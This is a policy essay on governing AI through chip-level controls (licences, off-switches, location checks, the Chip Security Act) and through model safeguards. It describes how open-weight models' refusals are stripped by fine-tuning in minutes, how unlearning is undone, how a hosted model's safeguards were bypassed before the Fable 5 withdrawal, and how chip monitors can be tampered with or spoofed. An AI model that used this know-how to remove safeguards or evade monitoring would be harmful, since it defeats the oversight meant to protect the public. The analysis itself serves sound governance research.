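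Nvidia may have combined a fixed limit with recognition of particular workloads in the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China with 29% less AI performance than the ordinary version. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays a forum user's claim that the card locks after three seconds of certain AI or mining work and will not operate alongside other cards. Nvidia had not explained how the card met the export rules. Liu's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* reports that its successor had 25% less memory and memory bandwidth. Those reductions apply to every program, so the card does not need to recognise what is running, but they also affect people who only want to play games.

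A chip's location is a more direct test of some rules, such as a law that bans certain chips from a country. Timing signals from known servers could give a rough estimate of where a chip is. Longview sought accuracy of 100 to 500 kilometres, enough to place most chips in the right country, though not those near a border. But a chip in a permitted country can still do work over a network for a customer in the country the law was meant to exclude.

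## Operating limits built into AI chips

An operating licence makes a chip stop working when nobody renews its permission to run, although the chip cannot detect what its user intends. CNAS compares the licence to the product key that unlocks commercial software, except that the chip's owner has to keep getting new ones. Companies already use licences to control some hardware. Intel, for example, makes customers buy a licence to switch on certain functions of its chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

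Supporters most often want operating limits in order to enforce US restrictions on chip sales to China. If a chip needs a new licence every month, a smuggler who gets it across a border must also deceive the licensing office every month.

### How an operating licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal design for an operating limit that manufacturers might add to existing chips by updating the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip.

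The licence is a small file that lists a licence number, the chip it is for, and how much that chip may run. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key, just as later consoles check the signatures on their software.

When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence and checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before. If all three checks pass, the chip permanently records the number and adds the licence's allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, a throttle cuts the chip's performance or stops it until the owner supplies another licence.

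Suppose a chip runs at 1.8 billion clock cycles a second. Running it continuously for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, takes about 4.7 × 10^15 cycles, and the regulator issues licence number 12 for that amount. The chip last used number 11, so it accepts the new licence, and a month later the meter reaches zero. If the owner has number 13 ready, the work continues. If he loads number 12 again, the chip rejects it because 12 is no longer higher than the last number used. If he copies number 12 to the chip next to it, that chip rejects it because the licence names a different chip.

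The designer decides how far the chip then slows. Petrie's version halts completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. A 30-day job would then take more than eight years, which for training a large model is hardly different from stopping.

The meter in this example measures only time, whatever work the chip is doing. Petrie therefore expected the licence to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to recognise one calculation among many. A designer could also meter energy, multiplications or the data passing to and from memory. Using several meters makes tampering harder, because if an owner slowed one down, its readings would no longer match the others.

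The chip has to record used licences in memory that its owner can't rewrite, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each licence used up one of 100 spare bits, the bits would last less than two years with weekly licences and more than eight with monthly ones. But if a regulator learns the day after issuing a monthly licence that the chip has been smuggled, it can do nothing to the chip for the other 29 days. The owner might also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator demand proof that the chip has used its old licences before sending new ones.

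In Petrie's design, the chip also loses its remaining allowance when the owner switches it off. This is a nuisance for honest owners, who would need a new licence after every power cut.

### The licence compared with the 10NES

| Part | 10NES | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of permission | A key chip in the cartridge | A signed file |
| Who holds the key | Every customer has a key chip, and the console's lock contains the same program | The regulator holds the private key; the chip has only the public one |
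| Device identity | None: any key opens any lock in the same region | Each licence works on one chip |
| Protection against reuse | A new exchange each time, from one of 16 sequences, but the key chip never expires | The chip rejects any licence number it has already passed |
| Meter | None | Counts cycles or another measure of use |
| Throttle | The lock keeps resetting the console | The chip slows down or halts |
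| If the permission is missing | The game does not run | The chip does not run at full speed |
| If the owner disables the control | Fails open in the usual cases | Meant to fail closed, but can fail open if the owner disables the meter or throttle |

The signature and the device identity deal with the two tricks that worked best against Nintendo. Nobody could build a licence-making equivalent of Tengen's Rabbit by studying the chip. Borrowing a genuine permission, as the Australian cartridge did, would fail because each licence is valid for only one chip. The regulator's private key becomes the main target, since a thief could use it to license every chip, which would be a class break. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators so that stealing one key is not enough.

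The throttle is the part of the design most like Nintendo's lock. Petrie acknowledges that an owner might tamper with the meter so that it undercounts, use the chip in a way that avoids the check, or disable the halt. In each case the chip would keep running at full speed, much as the NES kept running when its lock stopped sending resets. Secure boot, which protected the Xbox One's software, can keep an owner from installing firmware that lacks the licence check, but it does not protect the circuits the firmware depends on. Petrie therefore claims only that physical attacks on the firmware version might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

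A network fault could stop an honest owner's chip by cutting the owner off from the regulator. Licences that last for days or weeks give people time to fix it. In an emergency, somebody could carry the licence files to the data centre on a storage device.

### Building the control into the computation

The owner of an NES could disable the lock-out chip because the console did not need it to run a game. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) tried to remove that weakness by having the control perform some of the AI chip's ordinary work.

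The design spreads thousands of tiny off-switches across the chip. Each one performs a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data, and has its own meter and circuit for checking signatures. Its usage allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. To get more, the off-switch generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises use. That party signs a licence valid only for that number. If no licence arrives, the off-switch stops doing its job and the chip produces errors.

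An old licence does not work because it was issued for a different random number. The 10NES varied its exchanges in the same way, but it had only 16 possibilities, compared with 2^128 (a 39-digit number) for Petrie's off-switches.

Petrie argues that putting many off-switches on a chip reverses an attacker's usual advantage of needing to succeed only once, because the attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the work they do. The switches would also take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, or half a percent.

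But a flaw in how the off-switches accept licences would defeat every copy at once, however many there were. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip, some based on different mathematics and some on no cryptography. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also says 40,000 transistors would probably not be enough once designers add protection against attacks on the power supply, which smart cards and payment terminals have needed. It classes these off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

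*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design called FlexHEG, which concentrates control in a second processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect all the data and instructions passing in either direction. A sealed enclosure holds both the chip and the processor. If a sensor detects an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the private key with which it signs reports about its own use, and can no longer prove anything to an inspector. The makers could also have the device blow thousands of microscopic fuses to destroy the AI chip.

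The guarantee processor is programmable, so it could apply more detailed rules than a licence that only counts cycles. It could count the computation that went into a model, and either report that the total was below some limit or block any computation beyond it. It could also encrypt a model's weights before they leave the device, so that only other approved devices could read them. Someone with one of those devices could use the model but not copy it or remove its safeguards.

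Controls built into the chip could partly address the problem of a burglar who asks a model about locks, because they could ensure that a program judging the content of requests runs beside the model, even on his own machine. This works only if nobody has already leaked the weights, because anyone can run a copied model on a chip without these controls.

One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of off-switches, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published a figure for how much the AI chip would slow down with the guarantee processor handling all its traffic. According to the proposal, early versions are likely to compromise on security.

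### Measuring where a chip is

A location check shows roughly where a chip is but does not restrict it. A server in a known place sends the chip a random question over the internet, the chip signs an answer with its own private key, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If an answer returns to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 600 kilometres, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away and cannot be in China.

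If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes much of China, or it could be in the next building behind a slow connection. A short delay can prove that a chip is near a server, but a long one cannot prove that it is far away, so narrowing the area takes several servers in different places. An owner can easily make a chip appear farther away than it is. Regulators could treat any chip that fails to prove its location as suspect, but this would sometimes flag an honest owner whose network was congested.

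*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that this method is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fool, and that it is precise enough for export controls. The method still depends on the chip's private key staying secret. If the owner extracted the key, another device could respond from the approved location while the chip operated somewhere else.

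Another group of proposals limits how many chips can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes chips that exchange data at full speed only within an approved group, or only with other chips up to a limit that a regulator can adjust. This would obstruct the largest training runs without affecting small jobs. But a few compromised chips might connect separate groups, and training methods need less and less communication between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

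| Mechanism | Effect on deployment | Effect on training | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Limits all use of the chip | Limits all use of the chip | Chip slows or halts |
| Embedded off-switches | Limit all use of the chip | Limit all use of the chip | Parts of the chip stop working |
| FlexHEG | Can confine a model to approved devices | Can cap total computation | Depends on the rule; it can also just report |
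| Limit on connected chips | Little, except for models that need many chips | Limits large runs | Chips stop exchanging data at full speed |
| Location check | None | None | Only reports, unless a licence depends on the result |

### The owner's physical access

The people restricted by these mechanisms would all have physical possession of the chips. Tamper-resistant designs make physical modification difficult. Tamper-evident designs are cheaper and ensure that modification leaves traces, but they are useless unless someone inspects the chip.

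The choice depends on the attacker. In the CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. A cloud company that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips might fit. In a covertly adversarial context, attackers will spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery, like a government secretly breaking a treaty. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large sums and don't care whether they are discovered.

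CNAS recommends starting with firmware licences for exports at high risk of diversion, then making chips tamper-evident, and later developing chips that resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspection. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years for the technical work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds about four years for such chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

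The record of trusted execution environments shows that further work is needed. These protected areas of a processor are supposed to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine, and many proposals rely on them for trustworthy reports. Researchers have defeated commercial versions with physical attacks. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that current ones assume an honest manufacturer and a holder who will not attack them.

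Supporters of hardware controls reply that manufacturers designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, not to withstand serious physical attacks, so a purpose-built design could do better. That is reasonable, but no such products exist yet. Supporters also argue that breaking one chip in a laboratory does not unlock 10,000 others in a data centre, which is true only if each chip has its own secrets. The first Xbox used the same key in every console, so extracting it from one was enough to unlock the others.

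*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that perfect tamper resistance is the wrong goal. For companies and well-funded criminals, the control only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state with its own semiconductor laboratories can probably break any individual chip, but it can't economically repeat delicate physical work on thousands of them. It might do better to plant a weakness during manufacture, which would then be in every chip. The paper's suggested model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material rather than physically prevent it.

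Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If an owner has altered 500 chips out of 10,000 and an inspector picks 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are untouched is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The inspector would find at least one altered chip about 95% of the time, provided the alteration was visible. If the owner had altered only 100, the chance of finding one would drop to about 45%, but 100 chips are not much use for training a leading model.

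This makes inspection the better choice in the covertly adversarial case, and it is the only one of these measures that needs no new technology. However, it is labour-intensive and provides no information about what happens between visits. It also can't do much about an openly hostile state, which could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. In that case, only strong physical resistance to tampering or an expiring licence would still restrict the chips.

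### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The location check may be the first of these mechanisms that the United States requires. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise about a study he co-wrote at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The introduction cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Feldgoise stressed how uncertain such estimates are. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows what share of the total that is.

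A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, has very limited resources for tracing diverted chips.

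CSET assessed five ways of checking a chip's location: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and remote positioning based on signal delay. Only visits and signal delay were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In CSET's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, visits never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. CSET still recommended visits as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure for accuracy as about 20 miles at best.

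CSET claims only that the method would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading it. Feldgoise thought it was impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a self-described non-expert, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The text also allows periodic on-site audits, so sellers would not necessarily have to use signal delay. Companies would have to report any evidence of tampering and any chips whose location they could not confirm.

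The original bill allowed 180 days for the first step. The department could now require stronger mechanisms only after an assessment due two years after enactment. It could then take two more years to do so, or decide not to. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The objection is sound, because inspectors can't rely on a sample if the owner can replace the altered chips before the visit.

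As of early December 2026 the Act was not law. It was one of three chip bills that supporters wanted to include in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by October. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Committee members wanted these bills in the defence bill too (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

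### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has reportedly been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises Representative Bill Foster's November interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, said that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this".

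This is the recollection of Foster, who cosponsors the bill. He said Nvidia never put the statement in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. But his account fits other evidence. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the Act, quotes Nvidia as calling location checks in software "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on the H100. Nvidia also has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November Voltgrid News reported that the company would bring location verification to AI cloud firms outside the United States, with no start date.

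The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nvidia can probably build a location check that works for cooperative customers, but it is harder to know in advance whether it will work against smugglers on a large scale. Trade associations have asked for validation on a global scale before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without first deploying it. A gradual rollout would avoid this problem, and companies could fall back on the audits the Act allows if the signals proved unreliable.

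Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be used remotely by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to treat a location check as proof of lawful use, but a weaker argument against using one to find chips that have left Singapore, which is the purpose CSET had in mind.

### The dispute over kill switches

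Nvidia has objected more strongly to controls that could turn a chip off. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that kill switches and back doors would help hackers and hostile governments and damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with software for locating or wiping a lost phone because the phone's owner chooses to use it.

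A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market, and had cited American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In July 2026 Beijing also denounced the plan to put the three chip measures in the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

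CNAS replies that neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back door is necessary. The owner loads each operating licence onto the chip, which stops only if it does not receive the next one, so outsiders need no way to send it commands. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet.

This addresses the worry about hackers attacking individual chips, but it moves the danger to the office that issues the licences. Petrie's list of threats includes an attacker who destroys all the signing keys, permanently disabling every chip that depends on them. Keeping backup copies of the keys in several places would reduce that risk, and using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft. Still, Nvidia is right that a system able to stop hundreds of thousands of chips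 would be an attractive target, and customers would have to trust its security to people they did not choose.

Better engineering would not satisfy China, because a foreign government that controls the licences could still withhold them in a trade dispute or a war. The FlexHEG proposal would share control among several states and publish the design so that each could examine it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and that the atomic energy agency on which it would be modelled works with its members' consent and cannot switch off anyone's reactor.

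The Chip Security Act would not create a kill switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a draft that prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and leaves performance throttling to a later study. Foster wants to go further. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, and in November 2026 he said he would introduce legislation in the new year requiring a licence to operate advanced chips. Nvidia's objection to kill switches applies much more to Foster's proposal than to the location checks now before Congress.

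## Limits built into model weights

Chip controls restrict whoever has the chip, whatever model it runs. A developer can instead restrict the model itself, ideally so that the restriction goes wherever the model does. The four main ways to do this differ in what someone with the model's files can change.

### Four controls

A filter outside the model is a program that checks users' requests, the model's answers, or both. A provider that runs the model on its own machines can make every request pass through the filter. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter, and the model will still work. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards, notes that developers can't control what goes into or comes out of a model that other people run.

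Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests to decline until it declines similar ones. This limit is stored in the weights, so it comes with the download. But anyone who has the weights can edit them or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. If that removes the refusals, the model answers the requests, so this control also fails open.

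A developer can also leave a capability out by removing material on the subject from the training data. Someone who holds the weights then has no restriction to disable. To get the capability, they would have to supply the missing knowledge, either through more training or in the request itself. Until they succeed, the model can't do the task, so this control is closer to failing closed.

Finally, a developer can encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, as in the FlexHEG design. As long as the chips' keys stay secret, the holder can't usefully change the file, and the model won't run without an approved chip. If anyone extracts an unencrypted copy, people can run and change it like any other open-weight model.

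| Control | Where the limit is | What the holder of the files can change | Does it fail open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter outside the model | In a separate program | Can run the model without the filter | Yes |
| Trained refusal | In the weights | Can retrain or edit the weights | Yes |
| Capability left out of training | In what the weights lack | Can add knowledge by training or in a request | No, but the holder may be able to restore the capability |
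| Encrypted weights | In the file and the approved chips | Nothing useful without a key | No, until an unencrypted copy gets out |

### The tests of May 2026

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how well trained refusal holds up on open-weight models. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using freely available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions on subjects the original had refused to discuss. Across the tests, altered models from Meta and Google responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) is a syndicated copy of the Financial Times article.

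The tests established that the refusals were gone, but they are much weaker evidence about the harm that follows. The article gives no figure for how many of the answers were correct, and a model that has stopped refusing can still be wrong.

The software's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The download figure suggests that many people use altered models without altering one themselves. It doesn't measure misuse, since one person may download many models and may want them for something harmless.

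Google replied that this was a known technical challenge for all open models, and that it rigorously evaluated its own before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it withholds versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta disputed the result. If a model's refusals can be removed in ten minutes, a developer deciding whether to publish the model should judge what it can do without them.

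### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Refusal is easy to remove partly because training a model to refuse leaves most of its abilities in place. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring the hidden ability back.

Researchers have tried to bind safeguards more tightly to the rest of the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making removal cost something closer to training the model again from the beginning. So far the results fall well short. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite a series of studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, undid the existing safeguards. (In each step, the training procedure adjusts the weights once in response to a batch of examples.)

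One method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, unlearning tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and researchers have undone leading versions by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Because the examples were unrelated, they could not have taught the model the missing subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

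Claims of resistance are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed dozens of defences but tested them against different attacks and measured success differently. It offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours building safeguards into open-weight models but calls the available approaches early-stage and technically demanding.

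The best published result comes from leaving the knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal. A simple program searched each training document for terms on a list. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage contained fewer than two of these terms, and the researchers kept these. In the stricter version, they discarded all the others. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

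They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion fragments of text. The filtered models did poorly on multiple-choice questions about this biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on text about it. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 300 million fragments, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training could withstand.

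That is a big improvement, but 300 million fragments is about one part in 1,800 of the text the models originally learned from. The experiment didn't test how well a filtered model would resist someone prepared to spend much more. That person would also need a large collection of the right text, though, which undoing unlearning didn't require.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a web search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, helped with this, but no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that a model ignorant of a subject might also search it badly, since human experts search their own field better than novices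 do. Nobody had directly tested this in large models. If such models do search badly, filtering is more useful than the experiments with supplied text suggest.

Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, made a different objection in the Financial Times article. He thought removing dangerous material could make a model "naive", so that it failed to detect malicious use. This seems a stronger argument against filtering hosted models than open-weight ones, because a hosted model that detects malicious use can refuse, and its users can't edit the refusal out.

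### The hard case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to leave hacking skill out of a much larger model, K3.1 Pro. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company described the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times that of the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

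Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on, although the company had not set out to teach it this. It traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

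It then compared versions trained with and without that material. Each task gave the model real software with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint, and three attempts to make the software run arbitrary code. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot released solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Kimi K3 scored 33.3% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%.

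Without the filtering, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails against one program can often try another.

There are two likely reasons why filtering achieved less here than in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot started from K3, so filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned, whereas *Deep Ignorance* trained its models from scratch. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful work. Answering a question about a virus often requires particular facts, and a filter can look for the documents that contain them. Finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as finding any other bug, and customers buy a coding model for that skill. Moonshot probably could not have cut the hacking score much further without making K3.1 Pro worse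 at programming.

Moonshot met its own standard. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open weights would help more organisations find flaws in their own old software. The defensive benefit is real, but because the standard is relative to the frontier, it allows open-weight models to become more dangerous as closed models improve.

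Trained refusal had done little to make up the difference in K3. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking tasks, according to results published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But K3 was less capable at these tasks than the leading closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

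### One altered copy is enough

Even with a guide, each owner who wanted to disable the 10NES lock-out chip had to open their own console and work on its circuit board. Once someone has altered a model and shared the file, everyone else can download it without needing a guide or the skill to alter the model themselves.

A console lock has to be defeated on each machine, but a model's safeguards need to be removed only once, because the modified weights can be copied. If modifying an NES took an hour, 10,000 owners would have needed 10,000 hours in total. A lock that took 1,000 hours to defeat on every machine would have stopped nearly everybody. If removing a model's safeguards took a specialist 1,000 hours and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the average would be six minutes per person, and the specialist would already have done all the work.

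The cost and skill needed for each device, which made the Xbox One's break so hard to spread, therefore matter much less with weights. Even a class break usually requires each console owner to do something. Tamper-resistant training makes removing a restriction harder only for the first person to do it, so it protects a model only if no one who can remove the restriction wants to share the result.

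Tengen's cartridges are a closer match than the modified consoles, because Tengen's customers needed no skill either. But Tengen sold physical cartridges, and Nintendo could stop the sales in court. Companies that run websites distributing altered models, or the software for making them, could also stop distribution, but they don't always want to. GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted the software in the Financial Times test, told the newspaper that it prohibits material directly supporting unlawful attacks. It allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

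The developer also can't recall a model. Anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and redistribute an open-weight model, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US Military Academy at West Point. Nintendo couldn't recall its consoles either, but it added diodes to new ones to make them harder to jam. A developer can put better safeguards in its next model, and people may prefer that model because it is more capable. But they can still keep the old one, or wait for someone to alter the new one, which took an hour and a half in Gemma 4's case.

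Copying weights costs almost nothing, but running them can be expensive. Stored at half a byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory would require at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Most people would have to rent such machines, and the rental company could refuse to run an altered model or put a filter in front of it. This gives some control over the largest models but very little over smaller ones that run on a home computer.

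### Hosted models and the June 2026 withdrawal

Users of a hosted model have no weights to alter or pass on, and the provider can change the model, add a filter or stop the service at any time. In June 2026 the US government used this arrangement to make Anthropic, an American company, withdraw its two newest models worldwide in one evening.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners doing defensive security work.

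| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the government's directive |
| 12 June, by 9:59 pm Eastern time | Fable 5 no longer answers |
| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores general access to Fable 5 |

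The Commerce Department issued the order, using export controls to bar access by any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Americans also lost access, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time.

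Willison (2026), a programmer, happened to be running a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The script received a reply at 6:57 pm Pacific time and an error message at 6:59, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. Nintendo could never shut off a console this way after selling it. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the order might have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but everyone who had downloaded it in the previous three days could have gone on using it.

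Restoring access to Fable 5 showed another advantage of central control. The government had acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the model's safeguards, which they had used to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it applied to every user at once when the model came back. Customers of a hosted model can't keep using an older filter the way miners could keep using an old Nvidia driver.

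The new filter also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary programming. The original withdrawal had blocked innocent use on a far larger scale, because the government's rule depended on nationality and the only control Anthropic could apply in time was to switch the models off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a model over one narrow flaw in its safeguards when hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

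The security benefit was probably small. Anthropic tested eight other models that the order did not cover, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic also promised to let the government test future models before release, which gave officials some influence over those models.

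The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that a confidential letter from Commerce told Anthropic it now needed a licence to export the models. Under the rules Commerce relied on, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export, but only if the technology is released to that person. The essay argues that treating an answer as a release is a considerable stretch, because a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Because users never had the weights, the government was able to withdraw the models completely, but it may also have had no export to control. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

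Central control also has technical limits. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to prompts that get around its safeguards. It therefore keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate such attempts, which reduces those customers' privacy. Users can also copy a hosted model through distillation, which involves sending it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the replies. The copy may be worse than the original, but whoever made it has the weights, and the provider cannot filter its answers or switch it off.

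## The argument from consoles to AI, premise by premise

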